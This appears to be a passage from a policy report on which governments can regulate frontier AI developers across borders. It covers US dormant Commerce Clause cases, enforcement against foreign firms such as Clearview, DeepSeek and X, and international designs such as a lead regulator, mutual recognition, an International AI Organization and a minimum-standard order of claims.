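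Courts have also limited what a regulator can order. France's privacy regulator wanted Google to remove certain search results worldwide, but in 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law required removal only from the versions of Google's search engine for EU countries. Canada's Supreme Court had gone further in 2017, when it upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its results everywhere. Within months, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. Google still had to obey it in Canada, where it has offices.

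### Pork, medicines and state borders

American states face the same question under the US Constitution, and the answer affects California's and New York's frontier safety laws. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that some state laws are invalid even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Its main purpose is to stop states from favouring their own businesses, but some courts also used it to strike down laws that in practice controlled business in other states.

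The Supreme Court rejected most of that second use in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, reproduced in Barnett and Blackman (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in stalls too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, and the producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%. They argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. The Court unanimously rejected this rule. It read its older cases on milk, beer and liquor prices as being about protectionism, and the producers had conceded that California was not favouring its own farmers.

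The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument too, but the justices disagreed about why. According to the legal scholars Goldsmith and Volokh in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an opinion by four justices is the one that binds lower courts. It holds that a law does not burden interstate commerce merely by making some companies' preferred way of working more expensive. Farmers could change all their barns, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. A majority of the justices still thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits in other cases.

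A footnote in *Ross* left open another challenge to laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a Minnesota law on similar grounds. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls the decision one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject since *Ross*.

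Minnesota prohibited makers of generic drugs from imposing an "excessive price increase" on drugs that reached consumers in the state. As Manatt's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law* (2025) explains, the law regulated only manufacturers, not wholesalers or pharmacies. It therefore controlled the price of a sale between two companies outside Minnesota if the drug later ended up there. The most important difference between the cases is probably that California's pork law applied to the sale of meat in California.

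The Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2025, and a district judge entered final judgment in November after the two sides reached an agreement. Another appeal concerns a similar Illinois law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026) that this law is unconstitutional for the same reason.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

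The first big test for AI came on 9 April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado law that had not yet taken effect. The law, passed in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical treatment. Three of xAI's six constitutional claims were about free speech or equal treatment, one was that the law was too vague, and two were about territory.

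In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI pointed out that it is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no offices in Colorado. Colorado's law protected every resident of the state, even outside its borders. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company that has no presence in Colorado and uses xAI's chatbot, Grok. If a Colorado resident visited the company in another state and Grok contributed to a medical decision there, xAI could be liable, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI also argued that it would have to change Grok for the whole country, and perhaps retrain it, for speculative benefits in one state.

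The example is well chosen because it resembles the Minnesota drug sale, with both companies and the transaction outside the state. But xAI acknowledged that it did business in Colorado and that Grok had many registered users there. If a Colorado employer used Grok to reject a Colorado applicant, the case would look more like the sale of pork in California. A court could therefore block the law from applying to decisions made outside Colorado and leave the rest in force.

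No court has ruled on the argument. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

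In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the new version drops the duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Developers must give their business customers technical documentation, and those customers must tell people when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them. The law does not cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. In discrimination suits, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. These changes weaken xAI's complaint about uses it could not foresee, but a contract with a hospital in another state could still raise the question of whether Colorado is regulating outside its territory.

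The pause also covers the replacement law. Colorado's attorney general published revised draft rules in October and plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the state. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but the pause will probably delay enforcement.

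xAI has also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It relied only on free speech and did not argue that Minnesota lacked power over a company in another state. In September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. xAI has appealed.

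### Do state safety laws go too far?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, thinks several state laws are open to challenge. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, two of its staff, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), argue that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models to Congress. They object that New York's RAISE Act could apply to a developer that trains its model elsewhere and never deals with a New York customer, if another company uses the model in a service there. Even a developer that forbade use in New York might be liable, because users can easily get around the ban. In their view, start-ups suffer most because they cannot easily keep a product out of one state or pass their costs on to customers.

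The point about start-ups is weak for frontier safety laws, because the New York and California laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and few start-ups can afford to train one. Perault and Ramaswamy's point about published weights is stronger, because a developer that releases them cannot keep them out of New York.

Goldsmith and Volokh's work supports the states, although they write about internet laws in general. They criticise a 1997 decision in which a judge struck down a New York law on online pornography, believing that no website could shut out the users of one state. Websites now routinely detect where their users are, for advertising, pricing and legal compliance. An internet company can therefore treat each state differently, much as a farmer can keep separate herds. A company that prefers to sell one national product has no constitutional right to do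 so. They add the condition that a state law should excuse a company that has made reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state. A similar defence in an AI law would answer much of Perault and Ramaswamy's complaint.

Some duties can't be limited to users in one state, even if the developer can detect where its users are. A developer cannot secure its weights for New York alone, so it has to comply everywhere or leave the state. The Supreme Court treated leaving as a real option for pork producers, which suggests that such a duty could survive a legal challenge. A court might be less willing to uphold one state's rule if it made a model worse or much more expensive for the whole country. The present laws mainly require developers to write plans, publish them and report incidents, so a challenger would struggle to show that the burden was clearly excessive.

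*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, also predicts that the balancing test will set the outer limit of states' power, but expresses more concern about how much room *Ross* leaves them. It points to another 2023 ruling, *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern*, in which the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require companies to accept the authority of its courts as a condition of doing business there. A state could use such a condition to bring an out-of-state developer into its own courts.

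Congress could override the state laws by passing a federal one. These constitutional limits don't bind Country C, so it has wider freedom than Colorado to make rules for an American developer. But Colorado can enforce a judgment in California, because the Constitution generally requires states to honour each other's judgments, while Country C has no guarantee that California would enforce one of its judgments.

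### How tax authorities collect from absent sellers

The simplest method is to make payment easy. Many countries let a foreign seller of digital services register for VAT online, without opening an office. A seller from outside the EU can register in one member state and make a single quarterly payment, which that state divides among the countries where the customers live. If the customer is a business, it usually pays the VAT to its own tax authority, so the authority doesn't have to collect it from the foreign seller.

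A large seller has little reason to refuse, because the tax is a fixed percentage of the price, the seller can add it to customers' bills, and its competitors owe it too. Smaller sellers are harder to find, so governments also collect through platforms. When someone in the EU buys an app, the law normally treats the app store as the seller, so Apple or Google pays the VAT for the developer. The tax authority then has to check a few companies with local businesses rather than thousands of developers abroad.

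If a seller will not cooperate, a government can have banks or card companies collect the tax when the customer pays. In Uruguay, card companies withhold tax from payments to foreign suppliers of digital services. Costa Rica publishes a list of foreign suppliers, and banks add 13% VAT when a customer pays one of them by card, unless the supplier registers and collects the tax itself. The banks comply because they are in the country and need its licence. This method misses payments made by bank transfer or through a reseller abroad, and a card company often cannot tell exactly what the customer bought.

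These methods work because a tax authority needs only to collect money, which local companies already handle. A bank can withhold a tenth of a subscription payment, but it cannot test a model or protect its weights. Country C could use payments to pressure the developer, but only the developer could carry out the safety duties.

### Representatives and fines

AI laws try to solve part of this problem by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint one before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses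 systemic risk.

A foreign developer's EU representative gives officials an address and documents, but few assets to seize. The EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall only on the developer. VAT law can be stricter, since several EU countries make a tax representative liable for the foreign company's unpaid VAT. A similar rule for AI would let regulators collect fines from the representative, but representatives would then charge far more or refuse risky clients.

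South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative. The maximum fine for failing to do so is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too small to deter any company large enough to need one. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Country C copied the EU rule, it could fine the developer in the running case up to $27 million, more than three years of the developer's profit from the country.

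A country can base a fine on a developer's worldwide turnover and still be unable to collect it. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws, and most American states have adopted a uniform law on foreign judgments that excludes fines and taxes. If the developer kept all its money in the United States, Country C would have to persuade it to pay.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

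Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. European privacy regulators ruled this illegal. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million, France fined it €20 million and then another €5.2 million for ignoring its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. The total is €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it.

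Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It did not file an objection in the Netherlands, so it lost its right to appeal the fine.

In the United Kingdom, Clearview did go to court, to appeal a fine of about £7.5 million that the privacy regulator had imposed in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal thought was outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision. It held that a private company could not avoid British privacy law just because its customers were foreign governments, and that collecting people's photographs for its customers' searches was related to monitoring those people's behaviour. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider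 the rest of Clearview's appeal. The ruling strengthens the regulator's claim to jurisdiction but doesn't give it access to any of Clearview's money.

American plaintiffs did better against Clearview than European regulators. Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois privacy law by promising to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In a separate class action settlement, which a federal judge in Chicago approved in 2025, the company gave the victims a 23% stake worth roughly $50 million because it did not have enough cash. So it might not have been able to pay the European fines in full even if it had wanted to.

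European authorities can also put pressure on Clearview by punishing its customers or pursuing its managers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. Turkey similarly arrested Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus* after his ship reached Constantinople.

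### DeepSeek, X and the threat of exclusion

Clearview had no business in Europe to lose, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had users in Italy. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

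In June, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the end of the year, after the company made binding promises to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but it agreed to follow that law on a point where compliance was easy.

South Korea's experience was similar. DeepSeek appointed a local representative there. The privacy regulator had suspended downloads, but they resumed in late April 2025, after the company changed its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. In both countries, DeepSeek made modest changes to a service it wanted to keep offering. Neither regulator asked for anything as expensive as a new training run or better protection for model weights.

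App stores are useful to regulators because Apple and Google have local businesses almost everywhere. In June 2025, Berlin's privacy regulator reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content. EU law required the companies to examine the report but let them decide whether to remove the app. An order to remove it would be stronger, although people could still use the website.

Country C could also order a cloud company with a local subsidiary to stop delivering the developer's service to local customers, but it would struggle to make that company switch off servers in Country B, where other laws and contracts apply. Card companies could help by blocking payments to the developer. A 2006 US law prohibits payments to illegal gambling websites, many of them abroad.

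Brazil used several of these tools together in 2024. Musk's social network X had closed its Brazilian office in a dispute over orders to block accounts, and it then refused to name a legal representative. A Supreme Court judge ordered internet companies to block X nationwide and threatened to fine people who used a VPN to reach it. The judge also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a separate company that Musk controls, and took part of X's fines from them. X then appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines, and the block ended after about five weeks.

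Brazil was in a stronger position than Country C. X had more than 20 million users there, and the judge could freeze Starlink's local money. Seizing one company's money for another's debts is also legally doubtful when they only share a controlling owner. But the case shows that a large market can make even a very hostile company comply.

### American trade threats

A small country also has to consider how the developer's government might respond. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulated online platforms and digital markets.

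In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Within two weeks, the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the platform law.

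The United States has gone beyond threats against Brazil. In July 2025 it opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of American social media companies, and added 40 percentage points to tariffs on many Brazilian goods. The president's tariff order cited Brazilian courts' demands on those companies, but also the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so it is impossible to say how much of the tariff was a response to platform regulation.

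These disputes concerned social media more than AI safety. American officials have also criticised the EU's AI rules. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the European Commission to drop its planned code of practice for AI developers, but the Commission published the code in July. The EU can resist such pressure because the United States also needs access to the EU's market. A country that depends on American chips and sells much of its output to the United States might give up a safety rule much sooner, as Canada gave up its digital services tax.

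### What Country C could compel

Country C can stop most of the developer's local sales by giving orders to the banks, app stores, internet providers and other businesses within its borders. International law would rarely prohibit this because the enforcement takes place on Country C's own territory. The developer would lose up to $8 million a year in profit, so that figure is a fair guide to how much Country C can demand. The developer might pay somewhat more to stay if it expected the market to grow.

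| Demand | Likely response from the developer |
|---|---|
| Appoint a representative and report incidents | Complies, because the cost is small |
| Check users' ages or restrict a feature locally | Complies unless the change drives away many customers |
| Provide an evaluation before local release | Complies if it can reuse tests done for a larger market; otherwise it may delay or skip the release |
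| Strengthen the security of the weights | Complies only if the extra cost is well below $8 million a year, or if a larger market already requires it |
| Pay a fine of $27 million | Probably leaves |
| Report on a model it uses only internally | May send a summary to keep selling its other models, but Country C cannot check it |

Withholding would not make the large fine much easier to collect. Suppose half of the developer's $40 million in local revenue comes from cards issued in Country C. Even if the card companies handed over every payment, collecting $27 million would take about 16 months, and the developer would cut off its customers long before then. Country C could instead hold back 10% of card payments, or $2 million a year, as a deposit and return it when the developer files its safety reports, which would be a better use of withholding because it gives the developer a reason to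 stay and comply.

If the developer left, Country C would have little power over it. The government could still punish local companies for using the model and arrest any executive who visited, but it could not make the developer protect the weights.

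## How could overlapping claims be shared out among countries?

Country C cannot compel much by itself, and if a hundred market countries each made demands, the developer would face a hundred sets of orders. Governments could instead agree in advance which country handles which duty, as they already do in privacy law, product testing, aviation and tax.

### One lead regulator

The GDPR applies in 30 European countries, each with at least one privacy regulator. Article 55 lets each regulator act on its own territory, so a company that handles data from across Europe could face all of them. Article 56 therefore gives the main role to a lead authority, the regulator of the country where the company has its only or main European establishment. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop.

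The lead authority investigates and, under Article 60, sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the countries' regulators sit, settles the dispute. The other regulators can handle cases that affect people only in their own country, and Article 66 lets them take temporary measures in an emergency. A company with no establishment in Europe has no lead authority, so every regulator can act against it.

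OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), it formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Italy's privacy regulator issued its emergency order against ChatGPT. The Italian regulator began formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority. The Italian regulator continued its case and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million for failings that included an unreported data breach and the lack of an age check.

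In March 2026 the court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Italy had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before Ireland took over, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. It added that under Italy's approach, a court would have to examine the infringements before it could tell which regulator had jurisdiction. Other regulators investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled decision was the only enforcement decision that Europe's response to ChatGPT had produced.

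*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot, no other authority can either. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. DeepSeek could halt all the cases by opening an establishment there just before the first fine. Under the Board's opinion, a transferred case should continue before the new lead authority, so the gap may not exist. But the opinion is only guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

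OpenAI's case in Italy shows that a firm can choose its regulator by choosing where to open an office, even after an investigation has begun. The Italian court made no finding about why OpenAI chose Ireland.

That choice is valuable to a firm if some regulators are slower or more lenient than others. According to the privacy group noyb, quoted in PPC Land (2026), Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, although billions of euros were under appeal. But Ireland completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed more than €530 million in fines, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) says the regulator has been in contact with several global technology companies about these products and the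 training of AI models.

The Board can also correct a lenient lead authority. In 2021 it made Ireland impose a much higher fine on WhatsApp than Ireland had planned, and the total came to €225 million.

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises all of them. A wider group of countries would be unlikely to accept one central regulator. It could instead choose the lead authority by where the developer's laboratory is, since a laboratory is harder to move than a subsidiary, and let the regulator that opened a case finish it.

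If Countries A, B and C joined such a scheme, Country A would lead, and Country C could object to its draft decisions. The GDPR gives this right to regulators in countries where people are, or are "likely to be", substantially affected. The same wording could give Country C a say over a model used only internally, if Country A told it about the model. If Country A stayed out, every member could act until the developer opened an office in the most lenient one.

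### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's tests or licences in place of its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes two working examples. China's aviation law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements for them meet or exceed the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has testing bodies review each other's work and does not let countries repeat a test.

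For frontier AI, market countries would accept an evaluation supervised by the developer's home country, which could save a lot of time. If a hundred countries tested a model one after another, and each took the twenty business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends, the tests would take about eight years. They could all test at once, but the developer would then have to give a hundred teams close access to an unreleased model, and each additional team would increase the risk of a leak.

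Mutual recognition works only if a test result means much the same in both countries. The result of a test for dangerous abilities depends on how hard the testers try, which version of the model they use and whether its safeguards are switched on. Countries would have to agree on these points and on how much a developer may change a model before it needs a new test. Regulators can learn each other's methods by working together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the American and British AI safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 before its release. Mutual recognition requires more trust than joint testing because the second country does not test the model itself.

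Under mutual recognition, a mistake by the home regulator spreads to every country that trusts it, as aviation also shows. The US regulator let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its 737 MAX, and regulators around the world relied heavily on the US approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European regulators then insisted on their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. Country C would therefore need the right to suspend its acceptance quickly.

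Country C has more to gain from recognition than a country with expert testers. But if Country A requires no evaluation, there is nothing to recognise, and if Country A keeps the results secret, Country C has to accept them without checking them. The arrangement also doesn't cover internal deployment, because the developer never asks Country C to admit the model. The agreement would need a separate clause requiring Country A to share what it learns about internal models.

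### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for how well they regulate AI. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organisations. Its board would include countries with the most advanced AI industries, other countries, technical experts and civil society.

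The IAIO would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether it was able to enforce them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would have to license:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10^24
- companies that use more than a certain amount of compute for training
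- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

A developer would describe its training plan, data and hardware to its national regulator before building a model, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would do the inspections, partly to keep developers' technical secrets from international officials. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

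Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products with any AI from an uncertified country in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. Under international agreements, each government usually hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. The IAIO could address this by making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

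They think world trade law would probably allow the restrictions, because it lets governments limit trade to protect life, health or national security. A tribunal might still ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

A bigger practical problem with the import ban is that customs officers can't tell whether a drug company used a particular AI model to design a medicine. So many businesses now use AI that a strict ban could also disrupt a large part of world trade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a simpler penalty, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. Governments can count chips more easily than they can trace the use of software. But the penalty would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips, as China does. It would also give the United States great influence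 over the scheme, because US companies design most of the leading chips.

### The comparison with aviation

The proposal borrows heavily from aviation. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but does not punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have similar policies. So a government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets has a strong reason to regulate them properly. ICAO also helps countries improve. After auditing Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent its own staff and experts from four countries to train local officials.

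Trager and colleagues report that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, and the figures do not show how much of the decline is due to ICAO.

Aviation rules are also easier to enforce. An airliner has to land at an airport where officials can inspect it, while a model's answers arrive over the internet. Nearly every government wants its citizens' flights to be safe, but Trager and colleagues point out that powerful countries' interests differ more over AI. Some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' technology.

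Three years after the proposal, no such organisation exists. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to agree on the structure within six months. In 2024 Belfield pointed to an international network of government AI safety institutes as a possible beginning, but the network was meant to evaluate models, not to certify countries. In April 2026 Ansari described international proposals to regulate compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and the technology they most need as the least developed. For example, chips with secure built-in meters for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. The IAIO could begin sooner by auditing laws and regulators, but those regulators would still depend on developers' own figures.

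In the running case, Country C would admit the model only if Country A, where the developer is based, and Country B, where it trained the model, were both certified. If only Country A was certified, the developer would have to train its next model in a certified country to sell it in Country C. The licences would also cover internal deployment, since the developer would need them before training. Country C would know that Country A had a competent regulator, but not necessarily what the regulator had found.

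### How the global minimum tax orders its claims

Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, applies to groups with more than €750 million in annual revenue. If a group pays less than 15% on its profit in any country, another country can often collect the difference, which is called a top-up tax. Suppose a group earns €100 million in Country E, which taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings, the top-up is €10 million. The rules set an order for collecting it:

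1. Country E can collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can collect it.
3. If that country does not collect it either, other countries where the group operates can divide it among themselves according to how many staff and physical assets the group has in each.

The group will pay 15% anyway, so Country E can no longer attract it with a low rate and has a good reason to collect the money itself. The same order applies if the low-taxed profit is in the group's home country. If that country taxes the profit at 5% and adds no top-up, countries where the group has staff and assets can collect the difference.

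Governments can put these rules into their own tax laws without waiting for everyone else, whereas Amount A needed a treaty that the United States could block. The EU adopted a directive in late 2022 and the United Kingdom passed its law in 2023, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. However, the final step does not count customers, so Country C, which has users but none of the developer's staff or assets, would collect nothing.

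### A minimum standard for AI safety

This order of claims is an inference from the tax rule, and nobody appears to have proposed it for frontier AI. Governments would first agree on a minimum for each main duty, such as protecting weights from criminal groups, having outsiders evaluate a model before release, reporting incidents and reporting on internal use. The home country would have the first claim to regulate. If its rules met the minimum and it enforced them, other countries would accept them instead of adding their own. If it fell short on a duty, the host country could impose that duty before or during training. If the host country did not impose it, market countries could make it a condition of sale.

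Country A would then gain little by offering its developer weak rules, because the developer would have to meet the minimum anyway. Country A would also lose control over how other countries supervised one of its most important companies. Most governments would probably prefer to regulate such a company themselves.

A gap in safety rules is harder to measure than a gap in tax rates. A 5% tax rate is ten percentage points below a 15% rate, but experts may disagree about whether a security law is strict enough or whether a government enforces it. They would also have to decide quickly, because the developer could train and release several models during a two-year review. The agreement could therefore treat a home country as falling short until the country passed a review.

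Market countries could divide the money from a top-up tax, but they could not divide a duty to protect weights. If thirty of them each wrote a security rule to fill the same gap, the developer would again face overlapping demands, so they would have to appoint one country or a joint body to act for all of them. Acting together would also give them more leverage over the developer. Country C can threaten only the $8 million of profit that the developer earns there, but a group of countries that brought in half of the developer's revenue could threaten about $90 million, assuming the same profit margin everywhere.

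If the developer used the model only internally, Country A would still come first and Country B second. Country B could refuse to host the training run until the developer met the minimum. If both countries failed to act, the market countries could make the developer's internal safety a condition for selling its other products, but this would not affect a developer that sold nothing. Country D could also act through its company that runs the data centre, so the agreement might rank Country D equally with Country B.

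### The exemption for American groups

The US government objected to other countries taxing profits that American groups earned elsewhere. When President Trump rejected the OECD deal in January 2025, he said it allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". The administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes.

A year later, the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed on a "side-by-side" package. The OECD says the package includes safe harbours (exemptions) for groups whose ultimate parent is in an eligible country with sufficient minimum taxes of its own. For American groups, this removes the second and third steps in the order of claims. Countries can still collect domestic top-up taxes on profits that American groups earn within their borders.

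The American minimum tax on foreign profits also lets a group average its tax rates across countries, so a high rate in one can offset a very low rate in another. Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, quoted by the International Bar Association, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax".

A similar exemption would do more damage to an AI safety agreement. Market countries could keep rules that apply locally, such as age checks, but would lose their claim over duties that affect the whole model, such as weight security. Exempting both American and Chinese companies would leave few developers for the agreement to cover. An average is also a poor measure of safety, because good security for one model does not make up for the theft of another.

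Governments may still have to offer an exemption to get an agreement. They could limit it to duties for which the national rules had passed a review, and have it expire unless a later review showed that those rules were working. The tax package includes a review of its effects, but American groups are exempt in the meantime.

### Who would do what in the running case?

This table assumes that Countries A, B and C have all joined the agreement.

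| Duty | Lead regulator | Mutual recognition | Certification of countries | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | A, with objections from B or C | A, if C accepts its inspections | A for the developer, B for the data centre | A, then B, then market countries together |
| Evaluation before release | A, with objections from C | A tests and C accepts the result | A | A, then B, then market countries together |
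| Incident reports | A, which informs C | A and C | A, which could inform the IAIO | A and C |
| Behaviour towards users | C, if the effects are only local | C | C | C |
| Internal deployment | A, and C if harm there is likely | A | A, with B checking the data centre | A, then B, then market countries through other products |

All four designs give Country A the main role as long as it does its job, because its regulator can reach the developer most easily. They differ in what Country C could do if Country A fails. Under mutual recognition, Country C could resume its own tests, if it has the experts. Under a lead regulator, it could take its objection to a board. Under certification, it could shut out products from Country A, which is a severe penalty if the fault is small. Under a minimum standard, it could join other countries in imposing only the missing duty.

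| Design | Agreement needed | What countries must verify | Consent of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | A common law and a board that can overrule the lead | That the lead authority investigates properly | Needed if their own regulators are to lead |
| Mutual recognition | Two countries are enough | That tests are comparable and honest | Needed from whichever is the home country |
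| Certification of countries | Standards, an auditing body and trade restrictions | Each country's laws and enforcement, and the origin of AI or chips | Not needed to start, but hard to work without |
| Minimum standard | A minimum for each duty and an order of claims | Whether the home country meets the minimum | Not needed to start, but either could retaliate or demand an exemption |

Mutual recognition is the easiest to start, because two governments could agree to accept each other's evaluations without waiting for other countries. A lead regulator is the most demanding option, because participating countries need a common law and must let a board overrule them. EU countries accepted this for privacy after decades of making law together.

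The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a board. *AI regulation* argues that too much is at stake in AI for countries to let others set the rules. It predicts fragmentation with occasional cooperation, perhaps among clubs of countries with similar interests. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group. Its members would trust each other with more information, but countries outside it might see its standards as illegitimate and have less reason to follow them.

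A group of large market countries could start a certification scheme or a minimum standard without either power, as long as its members could withstand American tariffs or limits on chips. To bring both powers in later, the group would have to persuade each to trust the other's regulator. Neither is likely to let the other's officials inspect its leading developers, so each would have to judge the other mainly by its published laws, the IAIO's audits and any test results the other was willing to share.
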